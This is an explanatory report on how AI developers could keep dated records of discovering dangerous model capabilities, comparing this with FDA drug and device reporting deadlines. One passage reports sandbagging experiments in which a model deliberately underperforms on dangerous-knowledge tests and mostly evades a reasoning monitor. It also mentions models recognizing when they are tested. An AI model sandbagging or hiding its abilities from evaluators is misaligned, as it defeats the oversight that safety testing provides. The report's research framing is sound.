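# Timestamped records of when AI developers learned of dangerous model capabilities

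## What a discovery record is and what depends on its date

A discovery record is a dated entry in which an AI developer records what it observed about a dangerous capability of one of its models, who observed it and how. The discovery date is the day on which, under a given rule, the developer counts as having learned of the capability. Makers of drugs, consumer products and nuclear equipment have long had to answer for when they learned of a danger, but AI developers mostly have not. The laws that cover AI developers more often depend on the date of an accident or product launch than on the date the developer learned of a danger.

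Developers have to find out what a model can do because they train it on large amounts of data instead of programming each ability. Even they often find it hard to predict a model's abilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable severe harm, whether or not any harm has occurred. Examples in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include skill at cyberattacks, knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the ability to manipulate people.

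The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law defines them differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and applies its heavier duties only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

Developers look for dangerous capabilities with capability evaluations, tests meant to show what a model can do in a given domain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says they typically cover help with weapons of mass destruction, automated hacking, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. Results depend heavily on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to draw out a model's full ability. A model may score poorly because it cannot do the task, or only because the testers prompted it badly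 or left its safety filters on.

Most developers also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that tests AI models, found thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, is the point at which a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. No test score corresponds exactly to that wording. Somebody has to look at the scores and decide that the model has got there, and this can take weeks. (Two of the companies, xAI and Magic, lean more on numerical benchmarks.)

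Meanwhile the developer may already be using the model internally. Internal deployment usually means use by the developer alone. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues prefer to define it by task, so that a model counts if the developer uses it for privileged work such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Under either definition, internal use before release is common. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that their developers appear to have used internally before release. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites an older delay, the six months that OpenAI reported spending on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4.

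The best-documented recent gap comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company decided not to release generally, largely because of its hacking skills. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic opened an early version to internal use on February 24, 2026, and published the card 42 days later, on April 7. Some outsiders knew sooner because Anthropic had given the model to external testers, including government organizations. The time from discovery to publication could be shorter or longer than 42 days, because Anthropic's account of its release decision doesn't date the test that first showed the hacking skills. That test could have come after internal use began, or earlier, while the model was still in training.

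### What the record would contain

Discovery records have no agreed form. The nearest thing to a template is a checklist for published reports on chemical and biological tests, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They ask developers to state the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores. They also ask which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant.

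Most of this also applies to discovery records. The model version matters because a developer tests many. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at several points in training and also keeps "helpful only" versions without safeguards, so an entry that reads "the model passed" doesn't identify which version passed. Writing down in advance what would count as a positive result matters even more for a record than for a published report, because otherwise the company can decide afterwards whether it discovered anything. A note of disagreement preserves the view of an engineer who took the result seriously on the first day, whatever the committee concluded later.

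McCaslin and colleagues ask how long the company allowed for interpreting results before deployment, but their summary checklist has no entry for the date of any test. A discovery record would have to include when the test ran, when a person first read the result, whom that person told and when, and when the company decided what the result meant. Automated tests can finish when nobody is watching, so the run and the first reading may fall on different days.

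### Recording, reporting and publishing

A law can impose three separate duties that people often confuse. A duty to record requires a company to write information down and keep it, but not necessarily to show it to anyone outside. A duty to report requires the company to send information to an authority, usually by a deadline and often in confidence. A duty to publish requires it to make information public. One act of the California Legislature contains examples of all three. Developers must keep for five years any information they redact from their published documents, report certain incidents to a state office within 15 days, and publish a transparency report when they release a model. None of these provisions requires a developer to record when it discovered a capability.

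The duties carry different risks. Publishing the details of a weapons test could help malicious readers, and announcing a jump in ability could spur competitors. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest high-level summaries for the public and fuller details for regulators and trusted third parties. A record kept inside the company avoids most of these risks, but an opponent may later demand it in court, and fear of that could lead companies to test less or write less down.

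Deciding when to record a finding is also easier than deciding when to disclose it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, treat documentation and disclosure as separate steps and leave open when disclosure should happen. It could come a fixed number of days before or after deployment, or when a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk, though they concede that such a level may be harder to define. A company that only records a finding can write the entry on the day of the test and argue about its significance later.

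The duties also depend on one another. In October 2024, a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed about California's vetoed AI bill SB 1047 jointly proposed a disclosure rule in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Under their rule, the public should be told when a lab "first observes" that a model has reached a major new capability, as measured by the lab's own safety plan. A government institute could tell the public without naming the lab. An outsider could hardly check whether a lab had complied without dated entries showing when it first observed the capability.

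### Incidents and capabilities

An incident is something that has happened, such as the theft of a model or an attack that a model helped someone carry out, while a capability is something a model could do. Laws and databases have so far covered incidents much more than capabilities. Most of the critical safety incidents that the California Legislature made reportable involve death, injury or other harm. A model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception also counts, even if nobody is injured, but that is still an event. A model that could help design a pathogen, but that nobody has yet used to do so, does not qualify. Kolt and colleagues list evidence of dangerous capabilities separately from harms and near misses, and would have developers report both. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Moran, would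 also cover some capabilities.

Investigators can compare the date of an incident with the date the company found out about it, but a capability has no such event behind it. It may exist in a model for weeks before anyone runs the right test, so the only dates available are those on which people tested the model, read the results, confirmed them or made decisions about them. A company that looks harder will have an earlier discovery date than one that looks less hard at an identical model, which makes the discovery date an awkward legal trigger.

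*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A developer can test a model in good faith in March, find nothing, and then find the capability in April with better prompts. Positive results are also uncertain, because benchmark results alone do not reliably predict what a model can do in the real world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Several developers have released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is not obvious whether such a developer has discovered a capability, or what date should be recorded for its doubt.

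### Thirty-five days at an invented company

Suppose a developer is testing an internal model for hacking skill and has set an alert level, a score that prompts a closer look. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical rule that the developer must report a dangerous capability within 15 days of learning of it, the period California allows for reporting incidents. The table includes weekdays because some rules count only working days.

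| Day | Weekday | Event | Report due, if the clock starts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday | An automated test passes the alert level | Day 15 |
| 4 | Friday | A rerun with better elicitation repeats the result | Day 19 |
| 11 | Friday | Outside experts confirm it | Day 26 |
| 20 | Sunday | The safety committee declares the threshold crossed | Day 35 |
| 35 | Monday | The company releases the model | – |

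The most mechanical use of the date is to start the reporting clock, the time a company has to report. If the clock starts with the automated test, the authority receives the report by day 15 and has 20 days to ask questions before release. If it starts with the committee's declaration, the report can arrive on the day of release, even though the company has done nothing differently.

In an injury lawsuit, the date is evidence of what the company knew when it acted. Suppose a criminal uses the released model to attack a hospital on day 50, and patients sue. The company knew of the danger by the release on day 35 whichever date is used, so the dispute would be over whether it had five weeks or 15 days to add safeguards or postpone the release. If a thief copies the model on day 9 and uses it that night, the choice of date determines whether the company knew of the danger by then. Older industries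 show why plaintiffs care about what a company knew. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and that the asbestos industry called its products benign despite internal research to the contrary. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) draw similar lessons from tobacco, where companies ended up paying heavily in drawn-out litigation, but they say they do not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

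The discovery date also matters to investors if the company makes statements about its models during this period. Suppose that on day 14 its chief executive tells shareholders that none of its models has shown serious hacking ability. If the company learned of the ability only on day 20, the statement was mistaken but perhaps honest. If it learned on day 0, 4 or 11, the shareholders have a grievance, provided that the ability was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important enough to want to know about. Evidence would then be needed to establish who had told the chief executive what, and when.

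People who want to learn from the episode need to reconstruct it, and a single date is of little use for that. They need the intervals between events: four days to the rerun, seven more to the experts' confirmation, nine to the committee's decision and 15 to the release. If the committee took nine days because it had no meeting planned, other developers can easily avoid the same delay. A bill that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu announced in July 2026 would make companies preserve forensic records, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that investigators can work out what happened after certain incidents. A discovery record could serve the same purpose in cases where nothing went wrong, which incident databases tend to miss.

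When the company knew depends on what counts as knowing. On day 0 a computer logged the result, perhaps before any employee had read it. By day 4 the company's testers had seen it twice. Outside experts confirmed it on day 11, which removed much of the remaining doubt, and on day 20 the people with authority to speak for the company said that the model had crossed the threshold. Even if they agreed on every fact in the table, a lawyer for the hospital's patients would argue for day 0 and a lawyer for the company would argue for day 20.

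## When a test result becomes knowledge of a dangerous capability

The two lawyers can disagree because a test score is only evidence that a model has a capability. Between day 0 and day 20, the invented company collected more evidence, ruled out some other explanations for the first score, and made a decision. Each step can go wrong. Many of the real examples below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards. Astra is the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, the higher of the two capability thresholds in its safety policy.

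### From a score to a decision

An automated test can produce too high a score because the answers may have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw that the testers had described, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Test software can also reveal information about the answers. In a biology test, models had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions inferred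 that there was exactly one from a variable in the software with "single_true" in its name.

A score can also be too low, because safety training makes models refuse dangerous questions and a refusal counts as a wrong answer unless the tester decides otherwise. On 60 questions about the practical know-how involved in creating a biological threat, Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as failures and 90% with refusals counted as successes. OpenAI had set its alert level at 80%, so the scoring rule determined whether the same test run reached it. The company uses the higher figure as a precaution. An investigator who found only "63%" in a discovery record would conclude that the model had not reached the alert level.

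A rerun with better elicitation is meant to correct scores that are too low. OpenAI treats all its results as a lower bound because more prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more capability. For its hardest hacking tests, it let Astra work for many hours with up to 64 subagents. METR compared twelve company policies and found that seven state an intention to draw out a model's full ability and nine set rules on when or how often to test. A company with no such rules could run the same weak test for months and honestly record that it had found nothing.

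Better prompting may not help if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following orders in these experiments, so they show only that it can sandbag when told to. Still, they make any low score harder to trust. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the next generation's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and that results on some of the biology tests got slightly worse. He worries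 about sandbagging, though more from general suspicion than because of those scores.

Experts can overturn a result in either direction. OpenAI's specialists set Astra to attack a widely used browser, supervising it without giving it ideas. It had a working attack after 29 hours. The specialists then realized that this build of the browser lacked some of the real product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. It is unclear whether OpenAI discovered the capability at the first success or the second. The gap was probably short, but it could have been weeks if the retest had needed outside staff.

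Outside experts may also reach different findings from the developer's. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's specialists reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two teams may define "hardened" differently. Even so, two teams testing the same model in the same week could write quite different entries in a discovery record.

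Expert review also catches false alarms. In the first weeks of internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, several people at Anthropic claimed that the model had made major research contributions on its own. On closer inspection these claims "have not held up", according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. If Anthropic had set the discovery date by the first such claim, it would have recorded a discovery that closer inspection did not support.

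Finally, a committee has to match the evidence to the wording of a capability threshold. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. The expert-led tests that OpenAI describes targeted a browser and an operating system. Whether these and the benchmark scores amount to "many" systems is a matter of judgement, and a reluctant committee could have cited Irregular's result and waited. The committee stage can also have two dates, one for a recommendation and one for a decision. When OpenAI considered whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership then decided.

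*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a US government clearing house for reports of dangerous capabilities. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper independently said that existing definitions were too vague. They expected some companies to report too much because they feared liability for staying silent, and others to report too little because they feared that a report would fall outside any legal protection. Vague thresholds would have a similar effect on discovery dates, since a nervous company would record a discovery earlier than one that preferred to wait.

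More evidence can arrive after release, because people find better ways to draw out what a model can do. Three months after Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its test range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network with no deliberately planted way in, and both Astra models broke into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs with its safeguards switched off (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI had already rated both models Critical, so the institute confirmed what the company knew. If OpenAI had rated Astra lower in September, people would now be asking whether a better test that summer would have shown the same capability.

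### How much each result should change the company's mind

Suppose that before day 0 the testers at the invented company thought there was a 5% chance that their model had the hacking ability. Suppose also that a positive result is four times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't, as with a test that flags 80% of models that have it and 20% of models that don't.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. After each result, the testers multiply their odds by four. They start at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The automated test on day 0 raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. The rerun on day 4 raises them to 16 to 19, about 46%, and the experts' confirmation on day 11 raises them to 64 to 19, about 77%. The committee looks at the same evidence on day 20, so its decision leaves the figure at 77%.

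If a rule counted "reasonable suspicion" as knowledge, the discovery date would depend on how much suspicion is reasonable. A threshold of 15% would put it on day 0, when the company's level of belief is 17%, and a threshold of 30% would put it on day 4. Under a "more likely than not" rule, the date is day 11, and a report due 15 days later could reach the authority as late as nine days before the release. Day 20 is only the day the committee met and doesn't correspond to any level of belief.

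All this assumes that the three results are independent, meaning that whatever might cause a false positive in one test doesn't affect the next. Repeated tests often break this assumption. If the model passed on day 0 because it had memorized the answers, it will very likely pass a rerun on the same questions, just as a model with the real ability would. If a second pass is equally likely either way, it gives the testers no new evidence. Their belief then stays at 17% on day 4 and reaches only 46% on day 11, too low to trigger the "more likely than not" rule before the release. OpenAI's fresh version of ExploitBench therefore gave better evidence than a second run of the original, because a model can't have memorized flaws that nobody had published when its training data ended.

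The answer also depends on how likely the testers thought it was, before the test, that the model had the dangerous capability. If the company's previous model came close to the threshold, they might reasonably start at 25% instead of 5%.

| Point in time | Start at 5%, independent results | Start at 5%, rerun adds nothing | Start at 25%, independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 5% | 5% | 25% |
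| Day 0, automated test | 17% | 17% | 57% |
| Day 4, rerun | 46% | 17% | 84% |
| Day 11, outside experts | 77% | 46% | 96% |

Testers who start out 25% confident that a model has a dangerous capability pass the "more likely than not" mark on day 0, eleven days before testers who start at 5% and see identical results. Both groups could report their dates truthfully. A company that never wrote down its starting belief could also choose one later to get the date it wanted.

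A negative result is weaker evidence when elicitation is weak. If the test that flags 80% of capable models and 20% of others comes back negative, a 5% belief that the model has the ability falls to about 1%. A badly prompted version might flag only 30% of capable models and 7.5% of others. A positive result would still be four times likelier if the ability is real, but a negative one would lower the belief only to about 4%. A company with many such negatives has learned very little, especially if every test failed to elicit the ability for the same reason.

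Real developers don't know these error rates. Measuring them would require one set of models already known to have the dangerous ability and another known to lack it. So the calculation helps explain why honest people would pick different dates, but it would make a poor legal test. If a legislature wrote "50%" into a statute, nobody could check whether a developer had reached that figure. A score above a threshold set in advance, or a second team getting the same result, is much easier to date.

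### Finding a capability and failing to rule it out

A company needs strong evidence that a model has a capability before it can say it has found one, but it can't rule the capability out until it has strong evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose the invented company will rule out the hacking ability only when its estimate of the chance that the model has it falls below 1%. It can't do so on day 0, but it couldn't have done so the day before either, when it had run no test and its estimate was 5%. This kind of doubt has no natural starting date, so in practice the recorded date is when somebody decides to admit the doubt.

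In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI reported that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still unreleased. It based this conclusion on evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. By September 1, OpenAI had gone further, writing in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later.

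OpenAI took its precautions on the strength of the doubt, without waiting for the finding. By August 7 it was tightening security around the model, pausing internal work that didn't meet the new standards, and monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also planned tests with government agencies. California's 15-day period for reporting incidents doesn't apply to findings like this one, but it shows how much the choice would matter. Fifteen days from the evening of August 6 is August 21, well before the release. Fifteen days from the announcement of September 1 is September 16, when the public had already had the model for 13 days. (Officials who took part in the testing would presumably have known sooner in either case.)

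OpenAI recalled in the August post that it had also acted before a finding in June 2025, when it outlined extra safeguards and testing as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology. Astra's biology rating is still partly a precaution. The model scored above the alert level on three of four tests of whether it could help novices, but two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI therefore concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, and added that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Yet in its summary of the same assessment, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that Astra reaches the High level, which a plaintiff's lawyer would quote against the company's more cautious detailed account.

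A company can also conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold but remain unsure. Anthropic has a threshold for models that speed up AI research so much that two years of progress fit into one. It concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not reached it, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". That statement falls between a clear negative and an admission that Anthropic couldn't rule the capability out. If a law attached duties to the phrase "cannot rule out", companies would have a reason to prefer Anthropic's wording, and if it attached them only to findings, companies would have a reason to keep using "precautionary". The date on which a company changes its safeguards is harder to obscure with careful wording. That date seems more useful than the date of the eventual finding for warning an authority in time, though it is weaker evidence that the company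 knew the danger was real.

### Which dates developers publish

The case of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much of the timeline an outsider can reconstruct. The table lists the main steps as Anthropic describes them at the start of the model's system card, with any dates given there. The order of the undated steps is partly guesswork.

| Step | Date given |
|---|---|
| Signs during training that the model will have very strong general abilities | Missing |
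| A 24-hour internal review before wide internal use | Missing, but no later than February 24, 2026 |
| First early version opened to internal use | February 24, 2026 |
| Tests show a leap in hacking skill | Missing |
| Outside groups, including government organizations, receive the model for testing | Missing |
| Decision to offer the model only to selected partners | Missing |
| Publication of the system card | April 7, 2026 |

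Outsiders measure the delay from the start of internal use because that date and the announcement date are the two firm ones. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues count at least six weeks between them.

A rule based on suspicion might set the date at the first row. The early signs concerned general ability, not hacking in particular, but they worried Anthropic enough that it held its first review of this kind, to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. A "more likely than not" rule would probably set the date at the tests in the fourth row. A rule that waited for a formal decision that the model had crossed a threshold might never have produced a date. Anthropic states that its decision to withhold the model from general release did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document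 that contains its thresholds, so such a rule could have missed the skill that led Anthropic to withhold the model.

OpenAI's post of August 7 is better dated, since a reader can place the decision on a particular evening and the tests within a few days of it. The company's later documents are less precise. *Path to Astra* explains what persuaded OpenAI that the model met the threshold, but not on which day between August 7 and September 1 the company reached that conclusion. The system card's section on internal deployment places the earlier doubt only "soon after" the July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The account of the browser attack gives its length in hours but not its start date. One of the few other clues is the name of the fresh ExploitBench, which covers June to August 2026 and suggests that some of the testing took place in August.

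Both companies can easily keep a dated log. Anthropic lists corrections to its card on April 8, the day after publication, and OpenAI lists changes to the Astra card on September 9, 22 and 29. Readers can find out when OpenAI corrected its scores on a set of health questions, but not when its specialists first saw Astra break into a browser.

Missing dates also make test results harder to use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. It also warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. Without a date, a reader can't tell whether a test came before or after such a change. A developer may have reasons to keep a test's details secret, but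 its date would be of little use to someone trying to build a weapon. Competitors might learn something about the company's schedule from the date, but that is a weaker reason to withhold it once the model is on sale.

The newest system cards state ratings more clearly than dates. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rates both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for hacking and High for biology. It also rates Astra High for AI self-improvement, making it the first model OpenAI has released at that level. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting this instead of evading it. The passage doesn't date any of these decisions, so it establishes only that OpenAI had made them by November 17.

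## Starting the clock at first receipt: drug and medical device rules

Drug companies must supply the kind of date that is missing from OpenAI's system card. When a company notifies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that someone fell seriously ill after taking its medicine, the report must include the date the company received the news. The reporting clock starts that day, even if nobody has decided whether the drug was to blame. This is roughly like starting an AI developer's clock at the first alarming score on day 0.

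### Fifteen days for marketed drugs

The US federal rule for marketed drugs, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR), covers any adverse event associated with a drug's use in humans, "whether or not considered drug related". If the event is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it as soon as possible, and no later than 15 calendar days after first receiving the information. Serious events include death, hospitalization, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes.

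An inspector can check both conditions by looking at what happened to the patient and reading the label, without determining what caused the event. Most other events go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for three years after approval and then yearly.

After the first report, the company must investigate promptly and send a follow-up within 15 days of receiving new information. If it can't find out more, it should keep a record of its failed attempts. It must keep records of all adverse events it knows of for 10 years, including raw data and correspondence. Sending a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may deny that it did. A company that neglects its records or reports can lose its approval to sell the drug.

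### What a report needs before the clock can start

The clock starts only when a company has a minimum set of facts, so a rumour that a drug makes people ill isn't enough. Regulators and drug companies have agreed on those facts through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The current version is in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU on March 18, 2026. FDA published the US counterpart, *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026), as final guidance the same month.

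A valid report needs an adverse event (or certain other observations, such as an overdose), a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. "Day zero" is the first day that anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information to determine that all four are present, even if some of that information arrived earlier.

"Identifiable" means only that a real person exists. A patient's sex or rough age is enough, and a reporter can remain anonymous. But a statement that "twenty patients experienced" something doesn't count until the company can connect the event to a particular patient. A social media username doesn't prove that a patient or reporter exists.

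The guideline also covers information that nobody at the company has read. If someone posts the necessary facts on a website that the company runs, day zero is the day of the post, so the company has to check the site often enough to meet its deadline. The company has no duty to check websites that others run. If it reviews data from one as part of a planned project, day zero is the day a reviewer spots a case that meets the criteria. An automated capability evaluation resembles the company's own website, because the result is stored on the developer's computers whether or not anyone opens it. By that logic, the clock would start when the test finished.

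New medical information starts a new clock for the follow-up report, but a company's correction of its own earlier mistake does not. A similar rule would stop an AI developer from moving its discovery date by rescoring an old test.

### Clinical trials and medical devices

The rule for drugs still in clinical trials gives the company more control over the date. Under eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the trial's sponsor has 15 calendar days from the day it *determines* that the information qualifies for reporting. An adverse event qualifies only if evidence suggests that the drug caused it. One case can be enough for some rare events closely associated with drugs, such as certain liver injuries. For events that are common among the trial's patients anyway, the sponsor may have to compare rates between people who took the drug and people who didn't.

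This makes sense when many participants are already ill, but a sponsor that takes longer to decide also gets a later deadline. The sponsor must review safety information "promptly", with no set number of days. Unexpected reactions that are fatal or life-threatening have a stricter deadline of seven calendar days from first receipt of the information. That deadline applies only if the drug is suspected of causing the reaction, which still requires some judgement.

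Medical device makers must file a report within 30 calendar days of the day they "become aware" of a reportable event. Under *Medical Device Reporting* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), they become aware when any employee has information that "reasonably suggests" such an event has occurred. A malfunction that hurt nobody is also reportable if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

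The deadline shortens to five working days when the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The clock for these urgent reports starts when a supervisor of scientific, technical or regulatory staff, or an employee who handles adverse event reports, becomes aware of the need to act. They can learn this from a trend analysis, so the clock may start on the day someone noticed a pattern rather than the day of any one accident.

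The table applies these clocks to the invented AI company, with the first high score as the equivalent of a reportable event. In this example, an employee reads the score on day 0. For the urgent device rule, the testers' manager realizes on day 4 that the company has to act.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketed drugs | First receipt | 15 calendar days | Day 15 |
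| Clinical trials, most reports | Sponsor's decision that the information qualifies | 15 calendar days | Day 35 |
| Clinical trials, fatal or life-threatening reactions | First receipt | 7 calendar days | Day 7 |
| Devices, most reports | Any employee's awareness | 30 calendar days | Day 30 |
| Devices, urgent reports | Awareness of a supervisor or reporting employee | 5 working days | Day 11 |

The 30-day device limit looks twice as generous as the ordinary trial limit, yet it produces an earlier report.

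### How inspectors check the date

The FDA chooses which companies to inspect based on risk and usually tells them in advance. The FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Drug Experience (PADE) Inspections Compliance Program* (2022) tells staff that they may review a company's judgements about which events are serious or unexpected, because those judgements affect which events the agency hears about. A company that pays others to handle its reports is still responsible for those reports.

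FDA's *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026), a warning letter sent in March, shows how such an inspection works. In early 2025, investigators compared the company's reports with its source documents and written procedures. In one case, a consumer told the company on December 9, 2024 of suicidal thoughts while taking semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug. The 15-day limit expired on December 24. The case had entered medical review on December 16, well within the company's own schedule, but remained there unreviewed until the inspectors found it. Novo Nordisk reviewed it on February 3 and sent it to the FDA two days later, 58 days after the call. Three dated steps were enough to show that the report was late and that the delay occurred at medical review.

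Other cases never reached the FDA because call-centre contractors and Novo Nordisk staff had rejected them for lack of an identifiable patient, although inspectors found valid identifiers in the source documents. The company had noticed this problem in 2023 and changed contractors, but the errors continued. Its procedures also let staff reject an event if the person reporting it thought the drug wasn't responsible. Staff rejected the case of a consumer disabled by a stroke while taking another of its drugs, liraglutide, for this reason. The company's own investigation found that this exclusion complied with foreign rules but not American ones.

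In another case, a physician told a company representative that a patient taking semaglutide had been depressed and had died by suicide. The FDA found no record that anyone had followed up with the physician for more information, including details identifying the patient. The company had still not submitted the case when the agency sent its letter. Novo Nordisk listed many corrections in its reply, including a plan to bring call handling in-house, but the FDA found the reply too vague to show that the problems would stop.

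A conversation with a sales representative or a call to a contractor can therefore start the clock, even if nobody at headquarters hears of it. The rule allows more time when the report first reaches a separate company named on the drug's label, such as a distributor. That company may pass the report to the holder of the drug's approval within five calendar days, keeping a record of when it received the report and when it sent it on. The approval holder then has its own 15 days, so the FDA may not hear until day 20. An outside laboratory testing an AI model could record the same two dates with little effort.

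### How often companies are late

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic measured compliance with the 15-day rule in *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (2015), a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined more than 1.6 million first reports that the FDA received between January 2004 and June 2014. According to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015), 160,383 of these reports (9.94%) were late, including 40,464 that involved a death.

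Companies were late more often in reporting deaths than other events, meeting the deadline for 88.3% of death reports and 90.7% of the rest, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. That difference amounts to about 8,000 more late death reports than if companies had reported deaths as promptly as other events. MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events* adds that deaths were still more likely to be reported late after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other prescriptions, who had reported the event, and whether the report was on paper.

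None of this shows why death reports were slower. Companies may spend longer verifying deaths, as the researchers acknowledge, though the rule allows no extra time for it. Verification could easily explain a delay of a few weeks, but it is a less convincing explanation for the more than 5% of death reports that took over 90 days.

The true rate of late reporting is probably higher, because companies supply the receipt date themselves. The FDA has sent letters accusing companies of misstating that date and of downgrading serious events to avoid the deadline (Andrews, 2015, *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*). The study also omits reports that never arrived. Rita Redberg, the journal's editor, said that companies had faced no disciplinary action for late reports, which she partly blamed for the delays. Marinovic thought that either the enforcement was weak or the rules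 were unreasonable.

A newer study, *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025), analysed 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71% arrived within 30 days and about 14% were late, most of them by more than five months. The remaining 15% had missing or invalid dates. The release's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports includes these undated reports, which make up more than half of the total. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late.

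Device makers were demonstrably late with about 7% of all death reports, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports, although the undated reports could change that ranking. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that most companies can meet the deadline. The researchers recommended more enforcement. According to MedTech Dive, they also recommended requiring electronic submissions to include the date on which the manufacturer learned of the event. An AI law could avoid the same gap by having the regulator's system reject any report without a valid discovery date.

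### How far the analogy goes

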